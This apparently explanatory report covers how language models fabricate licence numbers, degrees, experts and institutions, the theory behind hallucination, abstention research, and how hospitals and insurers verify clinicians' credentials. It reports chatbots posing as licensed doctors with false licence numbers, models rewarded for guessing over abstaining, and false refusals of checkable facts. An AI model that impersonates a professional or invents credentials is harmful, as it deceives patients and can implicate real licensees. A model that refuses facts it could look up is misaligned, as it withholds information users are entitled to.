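# Grounding AI claims about credentials and institutions in authoritative registers

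## Credential claims and the records that settle them

A credential claim is a statement that a person or an AI system holds a licence, degree, certification, post or membership. An institution claim is a statement that an organisation exists, that it has a status such as accreditation, or that certain contact details belong to it. Hospitals, employers and universities checked both kinds of claim long before language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, existed. These models now produce such claims on request, and some of the licence numbers, doctorates and job titles in their answers are not real.

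Some chatbots claim qualifications of their own. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that bots on five websites gave a reporter false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers.

Other claims concern a third person. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Every model supplied a title, a year and a university. All three titles were wrong, as were the years, given as 2002, 2005 and 2007 for a dissertation from 2001. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT, so at least two of them were wrong. False affiliations also reach people who don't use chatbots. In June 2026 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained in a Techdirt post filed under *hallucinations*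 that a site named News-USA Today had, within two months, quoted five EFF experts who do not exist.

Chatbots also make false claims about institutions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" Claude said it was a closed-end investment fund and gave a full name and a New York Stock Exchange listing. The other two answered with a statistical term and a buying group. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots asked what the user had in mind.

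### How a model arrives at a claim

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first fit those probabilities to a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust the model to answer questions helpfully. The model doesn't consult a list of doctors at any step as it writes. Whatever it learned about a given doctor is stored in its numerical parameters. These stay fixed once training ends, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out, even though the doctor's circumstances can change.

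A fabrication is a specific false detail that a model produces without a source. It is one kind of hallucination, a broader term for false or unsupported output. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a common division of hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the documents or instructions the model was given. An invented licence number is a factuality error. If the model was given the correct record but misreports the expiry date, that is a faithfulness error.

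The obvious remedy is to give the model a record. In retrieval grounding, the model fetches documents or records and bases its answer on them. It often does this through a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software. For example, the model sends a surname and a profession in a fixed format, a register's query interface (API) returns the matching entries, and the model writes its answer with those entries added to its text. However, the model does not always use the record. *KARLA* (2026) describes a system that fetches facts from a knowledge base as the model writes. One of its tests replaced Bulgaria's entries with Slovakia's. Where the answer called for the name of the country's people, the model ignored the fetched entry and wrote "Bulgarians" from memory. That was correct for the real Bulgaria, but if a licence had lapsed last month, the same habit would produce the old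 answer.

An issuer is a body, such as a state medical board or a university, that grants a credential and can say whether it is valid. A register is an official list of people or organisations with a given status, kept by the issuer or by another body on its behalf.

A model can also decline to answer. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, separate safety refusal, where answering would be unsafe, from epistemic abstention, where the model cannot answer reliably. Credential questions mostly raise concerns about reliability, and abstention here means declining to state a fact that lacks sufficient support. But the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) applies the word to any refusal to answer, including partial abstention, in which a model declines and then offers a guess. Partial abstention works poorly for licence numbers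 because the reader still comes away with a number. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count a reply as abstention if it points out a fault in the question, which is useful when a user asks about a degree that nobody awarded.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. But a model can also abstain when it shouldn't, as in a false refusal, where the system declines to state a true fact that it could have stated or looked up.

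### Five facts in one question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Dr A, a hypothetical clinician, is a licensed, board-certified cardiologist in Ohio who trained at University B. The user is asking about four things at once and assuming a fifth, that University B is accredited.

| Fact | Who decides it | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: which person is Dr A? | No single body; courts and civil authorities settle legal names | Marriage, naturalisation, a court order |
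| Licence to practise in Ohio | State Medical Board of Ohio | Expiry after two years, suspension, revocation |
| Certification in cardiology | A specialty board, usually the American Board of Internal Medicine | A yearly status update; loss of every active licence |
| Degree from University B | University B | Very little, once the university has awarded it |
| Accreditation of University B | An accrediting agency | Probation, termination or a new grant, at any time |

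The first step is to identify the person, because every lookup depends on it. Anyone can search Ohio's licences by choosing a board and typing all or part of a name, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *How do I verify the licensee of a healthcare provider?* A common surname may well bring up several people, and deciding which record, if any, belongs to the right one is called entity resolution. Names also change. Under its *MOC Policies*, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) accepts a marriage certificate, naturalisation papers or a court order as proof of a new name and keeps the old one searchable as an alternate. A university's record carries the name on the degree. Dr A could therefore appear under one name in Ohio and another at University B, and software that required an exact match would find no degree.

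The licence has the clearest rules. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *License renewal* section, a medical licence expires two years after the board issues it, and failure to renew suspends it automatically, with no hearing and no finding against the doctor. If the suspension has lasted two years or less, the doctor can have the licence reinstated by applying for renewal and paying a fee. A doctor's status can therefore change to "suspended" and back just because a renewal form was late.

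Certification is separate from the licence, and "board certified" is incomplete until somebody names the board. The NC Medical Board, which regulates doctors in North Carolina, tells them not to advertise the phrase without proof of current certification from a board with suitable backing. It accepts boards approved by the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), by the osteopathic profession's equivalent or by Canada's Royal College, and has a further route for others. For cardiologists the usual certifier is ABIM. There is also an American Board of Cardiovascular Medicine, which has the support of the leading cardiology societies and a name that could hardly be more apt. It does not count. ABMS declined its application in February 2025, and the American Board of Cardiovascular Medicine (2026) itself describes ABIM as the "sole recognized certifying body" in the field. ("Sole" seems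 too strong if one includes osteopathic boards, so a doctor's absence from ABIM's records does not quite prove the doctor uncertified.)

ABIM no longer puts end dates on its certificates. According to its *Credentialers* page, ABIM updates each doctor's status annually and encourages credentialers to check again every April 1. It also lists a previously certified doctor as inactive if, for non-disciplinary reasons, the doctor no longer has an active licence in any jurisdiction. Losing only the Ohio licence would therefore not make Dr A inactive if Dr A still had an active one in Michigan.

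"Trained at University B" may mean a degree, a period of study or a hospital residency, and these leave different records. Many universities have the National Student Clearinghouse verify degrees for them. Kent State, in Ohio, stopped taking verification requests by fax and email in March 2025 and now sends employers to the Clearinghouse, which charges a fee, according to Kent State University's *Degree Verification* page. A Clearinghouse degree check gives the school, the degree title, the award date and the graduate's name. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Verification Request FAQs* allow requests from employers, lenders, schools and the graduates themselves, but not from journalists or private investigators, and do not list prospective patients. A failed instant check proves little, because the degree may predate the school's electronic records, the requester may have mistyped something,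 or the applicant may have lied.

Finally, accreditation is a finding that a school meets acceptable standards of quality, and it separates universities from diploma mills. Accrediting agencies make the decisions, but the U.S. Department of Education keeps the register, and its *College Accreditation* page links to a public database of what the agencies report. The Department's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* (2025) counts 52 reporting agencies and 7,499 reported actions in a year. Federal law gives an agency 30 days to notify the Department after it accredits a school, puts it on probation or withdraws accreditation, so the database can lag behind the decision by weeks. A school's current status may also differ from its status in the year Dr A graduated, which is arguably the one that bears on the degree.

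Suppose the Ohio board issued Dr A's licence on 10 June 2024, and Dr A, who also holds a Michigan licence, forgot to renew the Ohio one. If a model's training text ended in January 2026, it could only have shown the Ohio licence as valid. By July 2026, Dr A still has the degree and the certification but may not practise in Ohio, so a simple "yes" or "no" would not be an adequate reply to the user.

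### Easy to check and easy to guess

Dr A's skill as a cardiologist is open to argument, but the state medical board can settle whether Dr A holds an Ohio licence, because it decides who holds one. The Ohio Revised Code's *Internet directory of certificates and licenses issued by board* (2025) makes the board's online directory, with one exception, the "sole source" for verifying a current licence. For the same reason, health-care accreditors require primary source verification, which means checking a credential with its issuer or the issuer's approved agent. According to The Joint Commission's *What is Primary Source Verification and to whom does it apply?*, a copy of the licence is not enough.

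These facts have a regular form, which makes them easy to file but also easy to imitate. ABIM publishes model wording for its doctors: a name, the words "Board Certified in", a specialty, and the name of the board. A model can learn that wording from a few examples without learning which names belong in it. Kalai and colleagues make the same distinction between patterns a model can learn, such as grammar and spelling, and one-off facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In their earlier paper, they asked a model to give Kalai's birthday in day-month form, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all correctly formatted but wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that a model is more likely to fabricate about a concept the rarer it is in the training text, and most working clinicians are presumably rare there.

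### Asserting what is false, withholding what is true

A chatbot can fail the user who asked about Dr A by asserting something false or by withholding something true. If it says a lapsed licence is current, a patient may book with somebody who is not allowed to practise. If it reads an empty search result as "Dr A has no licence", it may damage a licensed doctor whose hyphenated surname the search missed. Withholding does less visible harm. The user leaves without an answer that was available in a public directory, and perhaps asks a less careful source.

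OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues note that the ranking is vague about how much worse a wrong answer is. They argue that this depends on the setting, because an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift.

It is easy to eliminate one of the two errors if the other does not matter. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses only a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would be safe to ask about Dr A, but almost always useless. Judging a refusal therefore requires knowing what the system could have found out. If a chatbot with access to the Ohio directory tells a patient that it cannot confirm Dr A's valid licence, that is a false refusal. If it says it cannot confirm the degree because the Clearinghouse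 would not accept the request and no other available source supports the claim, it has abstained correctly, even if Dr A did graduate from University B.

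## Why language models invent names, numbers and affiliations

A chatbot can invent a licence number for a doctor whose number never appeared in its training text. Some false answers repeat mistakes in that text. But *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a model will produce false statements even if its training text contains no mistakes.

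The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. A model that has learned arithmetic can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it, but it can't work out Dr A's licence number from Dr A's name. Unless the training text contains the name and the number together, nothing in it shows which number is right.

### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a training text has 10,000 sentences, each giving one clinician's licence number, and 3,000 of them concern clinicians who appear only once. If one more sentence is drawn from the same source, the chance that it concerns a clinician missing from the first 10,000 is roughly 30%, the share of sentences whose clinician appears exactly once. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. The intuition is that when many names appear only once, the sample has covered only part of the population,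 so many more names must remain unseen.

A model that predicts such text well must therefore assign about 30% of its probability to statements about clinicians missing from its training text. It has no basis for matching these clinicians with their numbers, so nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements. About 30% of the sentences of this kind that it generates will be false.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate in their 2025 paper. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among the N training examples, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N.

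The argument depends on the model being calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of "30% chance of rain". Similarly, the statements that a calibrated language model generates with a given probability occur about that often in natural text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model gave its most probable answers more total probability than they have in real text, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training should already have made that adjustment.

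### The bound and its conditions

The simplest result in Kalai and Vempala is a lower bound that holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples, contain no errors, and have at most one arbitrary fact each, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that the statements missing from the training text are, on average, equally likely to be true.

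In the licence example, 7/√10,000 is 0.07. If a licence number can take any of 900,000 values, there are 899,999 false numbers for each true one, so the term with the 300 is about 0.0003. The lower bound is therefore about 23%, minus any miscalibration.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". In their setting, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible answers and independent of the answers to other questions. Write E for the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ for miscalibration. Then for any training method, again with at least 99% probability:

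error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This version needs much more data to be informative. With 10,000 examples, the term containing the logarithm is about 0.90, which exceeds the singleton rate of 0.30, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate. With 10 million examples, 3 million of them singletons, the same term is about 0.04 and the lower bound is about 26%, less δ. The theorem also shows that some calibrated method would have an error rate of at most about 30.4% on those 10 million examples. So 30% is a fair rule of thumb for a calibrated model with a large training text, but for the smaller set only the older theorem guarantees anything.

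The newer proof uses the model as a checker. The checker accepts a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong responses, and it is tested on a mixture of half true responses and half random false ones. Apart from correction terms, the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice the checker's error rate. For a licence number that never appeared in training, the checker can do little better than chance, so its error rate is close to one half. A calibrated model that gives a number in such a case will therefore nearly always give a wrong one.

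Experiments support the general prediction more than the exact figures. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), simulations by Miao and Kearns confirmed that more novelty in the training set leads to more hallucination. But when Miao and Kearns (2025) treated the bound as an equation in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, the weights on its terms varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

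More training text may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows, and that developers remove duplicates from their training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under weaker assumptions the bound's error term grows with the training set, so with a large enough set the bound no longer implies any minimum rate of hallucination. Models could still hallucinate in that case, and the paper goes on to prove further lower bounds.

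If the singleton account is right, models should get some credential facts wrong much less often than others. Thousands of pages mention a large university. Country capitals are about as well covered, and models rarely get them wrong. But a nurse's licence number may appear on one directory page, or on none that a developer collected.

Singletons can't be the whole explanation, because models also invent paper titles. The titles of published papers usually appear in several places, such as indexes, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply a missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages, without web search. The researchers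 could not find the title in any of four indexes for 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, or for 35.3% of those from the five models released in 2026. Fifty of the passages had carried a fabricated reference in print, so this was not a typical sample of biomedical writing. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be another cause, since a model's parameters must store a great deal besides titles.

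### How abstaining escapes the bound

The theorem allows for a model that avoids all errors by always answering "I don't know". People who write about licences usually give the number, so a model that never does is badly miscalibrated. The theorem's minimum error rate is reduced by δ, which measures miscalibration, so a large δ leaves no minimum. The bound therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining. It does not prevent developers from training a model to withhold claims it cannot support, but Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that has stopped hallucinating should be poorly calibrated. Kalai and Vempala point to GPT-4, whose answers to multiple-choice questions became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

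Adding "I don't know" replies to the pretraining text is not enough to stop a model from inventing numbers. A calibrated model would reproduce those replies about as often as they occurred in the text and supply numbers the rest of the time.

Later training often rewards guessing too. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, even a guess at a licence number with a 1-in-900,000 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. A grading rule that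 sets a confidence threshold would remove this incentive to guess.

Some recent models do decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests from Topaz and colleagues and had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2% of all responses. When it did answer, however, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined at least 3% of requests.

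### The right form with the wrong digits

A model can learn the format of a licence number, or ABIM's wording for board certification, from a few examples. But it can infer almost nothing about one clinician's number from another's.

After "Dr A, licence number", the next token in ordinary text is nearly always the start of a number. If a model has no information about the value, its probability may be spread over all 900,000 possibilities. Each one is extremely unlikely, but the model will almost certainly write one of them. It is also unlikely to stop halfway and write that the number is unknown, because such retractions are rare in training text, as Kalai and Vempala remark.

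In a test on medical codes, language models usually gave the wrong code even though the prompt supplied the format. The Human Phenotype Ontology is a catalogue of signs and symptoms that gives each term a seven-digit code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two models from 2024 for the codes of 18,988 terms. GPT-4o gave the correct code for 8.8% of terms and Llama 3.1 405B for 9.3%. For the 40.4% of terms that nobody had used to annotate a disease, the success rate was 0.3%, which implies about 15% for the rest. How often annotators had used a term was among the strongest predictors of success, while the term's length and place in the catalogue's hierarchy mattered little.

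*From Memorization to Generalization* (2025), a follow-up, also found that models tended to get codes right when they appeared more often in the medical literature. Newer models would probably do better on these codes. But clinicians' licence numbers rarely appear in the literature, so the unused codes are probably closer to licence numbers.

Language models often mix invented details with true ones. When a model in the study by Topaz and colleagues named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was correct in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was real and the model had made up the others. A biography of Dr A could likewise give the correct hospital and specialty but an invented fellowship. A reader who confirms the hospital may then trust the fellowship too.

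### When an invented number belongs to somebody

Some of the references that Topaz and colleagues collected paired a real title with the identifier of a different real paper. One model gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

Licence numbers can collide in the same way. Suppose a board has issued 60,000 of the 900,000 possible numbers from 100000 to 999999. A number picked at random then has a 1 in 15 chance of belonging to a real licensee and a 1 in 900,000 chance of belonging to Dr A. If a chatbot invents ten such numbers for ten different people, the chance that at least one belongs to somebody else is 1 − (14/15)¹⁰, or about 50%.

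A model's guesses are unlikely to be spread evenly. If the board issues numbers in order, those in use may all lie between 300000 and 449999. A model that has seen some of them will tend to guess in that range, where 60,000 of the 150,000 numbers are taken, so the chance that a guess matches a real person's number rises to 2 in 5. The better a model imitates real numbers, the more often this will happen.

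All these invented numbers would pass a format check. Searching the register by number alone would also appear to confirm between 1 in 15 and 2 in 5 of them, because the search would return a real licence under another name. The same danger arises when a chatbot playing a doctor gives a number as its own, but in that case the number's real holder may receive complaints about the chatbot.

### Inside the decision to answer

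The statistical account treats the model as a black box. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. It uses three sets of questions. The first has questions with no definitive answer, the second has questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and the third has questions that require several documents, one of which is missing. Each set also includes answerable questions.

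The researchers took their main measurement just before the model wrote its first token, when it had a score for every possible token. This measurement, the margin, is the highest score among tokens that begin an answer minus the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched the model's full response 97.6% of the time.

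The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were paired, comparing their margins correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. So the models had information about whether they could answer. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the models were set to answer them.

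Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by attaching an adjustable dial to each attention head (which moves information between positions in the text) and each feed-forward block (which processes information at one position). They tuned the dials twice to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once under pressure to turn every dial up and once under pressure to turn every dial down. The parts whose dials resisted this pressure made up the "commit-abstain circuit", a median of 5.2% of the parts examined. Those that pushed towards answering tended to sit in earlier layers and those that pushed towards abstaining in later ones, where their effect often came too late to reverse the margin.

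Amplifying parts of the circuit changed the models' decisions, but it reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Up to threefold amplification of the parts that favour abstaining lowered the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised false abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the parts that favour answering lowered false abstentions to 21.0%, but raised answers to unanswerable questions to 41.8%. A small classifier that used the circuit's activity cut false abstentions to 12.7% and raised overall accuracy by 12.2 percentage points.

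Removing the parts that favour answering flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. If the two groups simply opposed each other, the models should have abstained more. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these parts also help the model separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and the margin did separate them much less well without these parts.

For credentials, the study's main limitation is that it did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. A question about Dr A's licence number is answerable because the number exists. The nearest parallel in the study is a model given a register entry in which the field it needs is blank. Nguyen and colleagues mention earlier work closer to the case of a named clinician, on circuits that recognise entities and cause hallucinations when they misfire. The study also used small models. Its classifier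 worked on two larger ones, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but the leading commercial models may behave differently, and outsiders cannot inspect them in this way.

### Real institutions, invented people

If one-off facts are the hardest to reproduce, institutions' names should be real more often than people's names, and telephone numbers least often. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this order, but in models that had been asked to write misinformation. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote false or misleading news articles on 60 topics, using a required format with fields for a source and a contact. An AI agent with web search then checked whether the people, organisations, publications and contact details in the articles existed.

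| Type of detail | Share that was real, by model |
|---|---|
| Institutions | 52% to 90% |
| Named persons | 5% to 36% |
| Publications | 24% or less |
| Contact details | 2% to 6% |

These figures come from articles the models made up when given only a topic. GPT-5.4's articles had the lowest share of real institutions, while those by Grok-4.1-Fast and Qwen3.5-Flash had the highest. The real people were mostly famous, such as Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve, and most of the real contact details belonged to the press offices and hotlines of well-known organizations.

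The invented telephone numbers followed a template. The models repeatedly wrote 202, the area code of Washington, D.C., then 555, and varied little except the last four digits. They seem to have learned the format of a telephone number but not the real numbers, though they may instead have been following a convention of fiction. American films have long used 555 numbers because they are unlikely to reach anybody, and a model instructed to write fiction may reasonably do the same.

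The same caution applies to the whole table. Inventing a contact is part of the task when a model has to write a false article and fill in a contact field, so the 2% to 6% does not estimate how often a chatbot gives a correct telephone number to a patient who asks for one. The agent's searches may also have missed real people who have little presence online, which would make the share of real persons too low. In honest use too, a false expert often comes with a genuine employer, so confirming that the institution exists does almost nothing to confirm the person.

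### When the question supplies the fiction

Sometimes the user's question contains the false name, and the model only has to accept it. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) tests for this. GPT-5.1 interviewed nine other models about eight textbook concepts, such as natural selection and Newton's second law. After three ordinary questions, it brought up a nonexistent expert, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance at Cambridge", attributed an opinion to her and asked the model to evaluate it. GPT-5.1 had instructions not to hint that the expert was fictional.

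A panel of three AI judges scored each reply for factual accuracy from 0 to 1. In 18% of the 360 sessions, the reply about the fictional expert scored below 0.5, meaning the judges found more errors than correct information. Scores also varied 2.5 times as much on this question as on the opening one.

The reported numbers do not support Baxi's further conclusion that the ability to reject fabrications predicts a model's overall robustness. The correlation between accuracy on the fictional-expert question and the overall robustness index is −0.817, so models that handled the fictional expert better tended to get a lower robustness score. This is probably in part because the index formula divides by a term that includes one measure of factual accuracy. The rankings also look odd. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last and was labelled "brittle", although only 1.5% of its replies were fluent but inaccurate,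 compared with 14% for the top-ranked o4-mini.

The 18% figure doesn't depend on the index, but it has two other weaknesses, both of which Baxi acknowledges. No human checked the judges' scores, and a model may discuss Professor Vance's supposed thesis out of politeness, without adding any claim about her.

Language models can claim knowledge of things that don't exist even when the prompt lets them say they don't know, which makes politeness a less likely explanation. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up bacterial species names and asked how much they knew about each. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species, but the models still claimed some knowledge in 33.6% of replies. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. It was 2.5% for the full GPT-5, so a larger model is not always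 safer.

The singleton rate has little bearing on these cases, because the training text cannot include facts about a person or a species that does not exist. A patient who sees "Dr Vance of the Zurich Heart Institute" in an advertisement and asks a model where Dr Vance trained may get a medical school and a graduation year, even though there is no such doctor.

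## How hospitals and insurers verify a clinician's credentials

Credentialing is the review that a hospital or insurer carries out before a clinician may treat its patients. The organisation receives a list of plausible qualifications, any of which may be false, and checks the important ones with the institutions that issued them. According to *NCQA's Credentialing Standards Help Ensure Safety and Integrity of Practitioner Networks* (Kolinski, 2024), the review includes the clinician's licence, medical education, sanctions and malpractice cases.

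Private accreditors set many of the detailed requirements for verifying credentials. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals and other care organisations. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit, is the largest accreditor of health plans. Federal and state regulators add their own requirements.

NCQA's *CR Accreditation and CVO Certification Proposed Standards Updates*, a marked-up draft of its 2025 rules, sets out the whole verification sequence. NCQA later relaxed some of the draft's time limits, but the steps closely match those in one insurer's policy, Partnership HealthPlan of California's *Physician Credentialing and Re-credentialing Requirements* (2018, revised June 2025).

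### The application

The clinician fills in an application and signs an attestation that it is correct and complete. The application covers lost licences, felony convictions, disciplinary actions, limits on hospital privileges, illegal drug use and malpractice insurance. If an answer needs updating, only the clinician may attest to the change.

Partnership HealthPlan of California also asks for a CV and copies of the clinician's licence, insurance certificate and any board certificate. It requires a National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies a clinician in federal systems. Staff use the copies to work out what to look up, then check the claims with outside sources.

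### Where each fact comes from

| Item | Main sources that NCQA accepts |
|---|---|
| Licence | The state licensing board or its website, for every state where the clinician treats the plan's members |
| Education and training | The school or residency programme; the American Medical Association (AMA) Physician Masterfile; a state board that verifies education itself |
| Board certification | The specialty board; the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) or its official display agents; the AMA Masterfile |
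| Work history | The clinician's own application or CV |
| Malpractice | The malpractice insurer or the National Practitioner Data Bank, for the past five years |
| State sanctions | State agencies, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) or the National Practitioner Data Bank |
| Medicare and Medicaid exclusions | The federal List of Excluded Individuals and Entities, among others |
| Permission to prescribe controlled drugs | The Drug Enforcement Administration or a state agency; a copy of the certificate will do |

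For education, NCQA requires insurers to verify only the highest of three levels that a clinician has reached: board certification, residency or graduation from medical school. If Dr A, the hypothetical Ohio cardiologist, is board certified, an insurer can confirm the certification without contacting University B. The insurer relies on the specialty board having checked Dr A's training. Even an expired certificate is enough for this purpose, because the training Dr A completed to earn it hasn't changed.

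Work history gets the lightest check. The organisation needs five years of it, and the clinician must explain any gap of more than six months, in writing if the gap exceeds a year. But the clinician supplies the dates, and the organisation does not have to call former employers at this step. Chatbots readily invent details such as past jobs, and a credentialing file may contain no independent evidence of where a clinician has worked.

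Fellowships can also go unverified. Partnership HealthPlan of California does not list them in its directory or mention them to members, and its policy does not count verification of a fellowship towards the education requirement.

NCQA also does not accept "Is Your Doctor Board Certified", a public lookup page run by ABMS, because the page is meant only for consumers' reference. NCQA does accept ABMS itself as a source, along with ABMS's official display agents if they supply a dated certificate of authenticity. A software developer might naturally choose the public page, but a chatbot that relied on it would fall short of what an insurer has to do.

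### Sanctions and exclusions

A valid licence is not enough for a clinician to join a network. The state may have restricted what the clinician can do, or the federal government may have excluded them from its health programmes.

Partnership HealthPlan of California searches five sources: California's list of suspended and ineligible Medicaid providers, the federal government's general exclusion list, the Medicare and Medicaid exclusions, the Inspector General's list, and the National Practitioner Data Bank. Anyone who appears on a sanction report is barred from Partnership's Medicaid plan.

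NCQA has reduced the number of sources an organisation must search for Medicaid exclusions. In November 2024 it required a search of both the state agency's records and the federal list, according to its *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes to the 2025 CR-PN Standards and Guidelines* (2026). In March 2025 it allowed the National Practitioner Data Bank in place of the federal list, and since November 2025 any one of the three has been enough. This saves work, but an organisation could miss a clinician whom one state has excluded if the single source it searches does not yet include that exclusion.

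### The decision and the three years after it

A credentialing committee of practising clinicians from the network decides cases that require judgement. It must discuss any applicant who doesn't meet the organisation's criteria and record the discussion in its minutes. If an applicant meets the criteria, a medical director can approve the file alone.

A restriction listed in a licence register does not always lead to rejection, because someone still has to decide what it means for patients. Partnership HealthPlan of California may make an exception for an applicant whose licence problems involved substance abuse and who has completed at least six months of successful treatment or monitoring. The plan's committee also considers how forthright the applicant has been.

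NCQA also gives applicants the right to review most of the information the organisation obtained from outside sources and to correct errors, such as another person's malpractice settlement appearing in a doctor's file.

After approving a clinician, an organisation following NCQA's rules checks for new sanctions, exclusions, licence restrictions and expired licences at least every 30 days, unless it uses an alert service. It also checks for adverse events at least monthly, up from every six months. NCQA's *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes to the 2026 CR-PN Standards and Guidelines* (2026) extended licence monitoring to every state where the clinician practises, including states where the clinician sees none of the plan's members. An Ohio plan should therefore find out if Michigan restricts Dr A's licence.

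The organisation repeats most of the process every 36 months. If a clinician leaves the network for more than 30 days, the organisation must redo initial credentialing.

### What counts as primary source verification

The Joint Commission allows organisations to check a credential with the issuer or its approved agent through letters exchanged directly with the issuer, documented telephone calls, secure electronic checks, or reports from agencies that meet the Commission's requirements. The organisation must do the checking, not the clinician.

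In effect, a hospital can't count anything it receives through the applicant as verification. Even a genuine certificate doesn't qualify, because the hospital can't tell whether somebody altered it or whether the board has suspended the licence since printing it. NCQA is less strict on some items. It accepts a photocopy of a drug-prescribing certificate, and it accepts a sealed transcript if the staff record that they inspected the contents.

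The Joint Commission also wants a record of when the check was done, who did it, what they verified and the result, which software could produce. NCQA's draft allows organisations to use web crawlers that collect credentials directly from approved websites, provided that they document where the crawler looks and their staff review what it collects. By that standard, a proper verification could include a language model's tool call to a state board, but not a chatbot's statement, without any record of a lookup, that Dr A is licensed.

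Some bodies count as if they were the issuer. The Joint Commission calls them designated equivalent sources, because it has determined that they hold information identical to the issuer's. Each has this status only for particular items, and the Joint Commission's glossary gives these examples:

- the AMA Physician Masterfile for medical school and postgraduate training in the United States and Puerto Rico
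- ABMS for a physician's board certification
- the Educational Commission for Foreign Medical Graduates for graduation from a foreign medical school
- the American Osteopathic Association's database for osteopathic education and certification, and for some other postgraduate training
- FSMB for all actions against a physician's licence
- the American Academy of Physician Assistants' profile for physician assistants' education

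A hospital can therefore ask the AMA where Dr A went to medical school, but the AMA is not a listed source for Dr A's current licence. The AMA does sell licence data, and whether a hospital or insurer can rely on it depends on the accreditor. In a table comparing its own products with accreditors' and regulators' standards, the AMA (2023) reports that its licence data meet the Joint Commission's requirements for a verification agency, but that NCQA and the Medicare Advantage rules require a check with the licensing board itself.

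The glossary's examples include no equivalent source for nursing education. The list is not exhaustive, but a hospital may be able to confirm a nurse's diploma only with the school.

### Ten principles for judging an agency

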